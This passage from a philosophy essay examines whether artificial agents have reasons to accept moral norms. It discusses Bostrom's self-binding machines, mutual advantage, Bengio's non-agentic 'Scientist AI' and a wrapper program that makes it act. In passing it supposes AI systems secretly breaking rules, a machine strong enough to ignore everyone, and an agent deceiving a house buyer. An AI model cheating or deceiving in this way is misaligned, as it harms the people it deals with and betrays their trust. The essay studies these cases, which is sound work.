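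Their argument suits merely instrumental reasoners because it appeals to ends that such beings already have. The familiar difficulty is that each of them would do better still by secretly breaking the rules. Bostrom describes a partial solution. A machine that wants others to trust it might alter its own final goals so that it values keeping its commitments for their own sake, and then let others inspect the change. It would then keep its word even when it would gain by cheating. It would seem to pass Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's test of robust commitment, even though it adopted the commitment for strategic reasons.

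This works only among agents that can inspect one another and have something to offer. A machine would gain little by binding itself to respect a baby, who cannot bargain, unless adults made that a condition of dealing with them. A machine strong enough to ignore everyone would have no such reason to respect anyone. Mutual advantage can therefore give many artificial agents reasons to accept norms, but those reasons lack the unconditional authority Kant claimed for the moral law.

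### An answering reasoner by design

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI", a system without agency that would explain the world and answer questions instead of pursuing goals. It would be an answering reasoner by design. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not cover it, because the thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, and this system is supposed to have no goals.

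If the design succeeded, the system would be exempt from the norms of action, though perhaps not from those of belief. But training a system to answer accurately might also give it accuracy as an end. Suppose Anna asks whether her house will sell by Christmas, and potential buyers will see the answer. An answer of no may put them off and so make itself true. A system with no ends would not choose its answer for that purpose, but one with accuracy as an end would have a reason to, and it would be an agent in the standard sense if it acted on that reason.

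Even without an end of its own, the system affects the world through people who follow its advice. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that guide a wearer through a task while she does the physical work, and they count the software as an agent that acts indirectly. But this software adjusts its instructions in response to how the task is going, whereas the Scientist AI would not alter its answer to get Anna to sell.

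Anna could connect the Scientist AI to a second program that repeatedly queries it for the next step in selling the house and then carries out that step. Together, the two would choose means to an end and correct their mistakes, so they would form a merely instrumental reasoner, although the Scientist AI itself would still have no ends. If the combined system deceived a buyer, Anna could not excuse herself by pointing out that the Scientist AI is not an agent. She chose the goal and gave the system the power to pursue it, and the norms of action applied to her when she did so.
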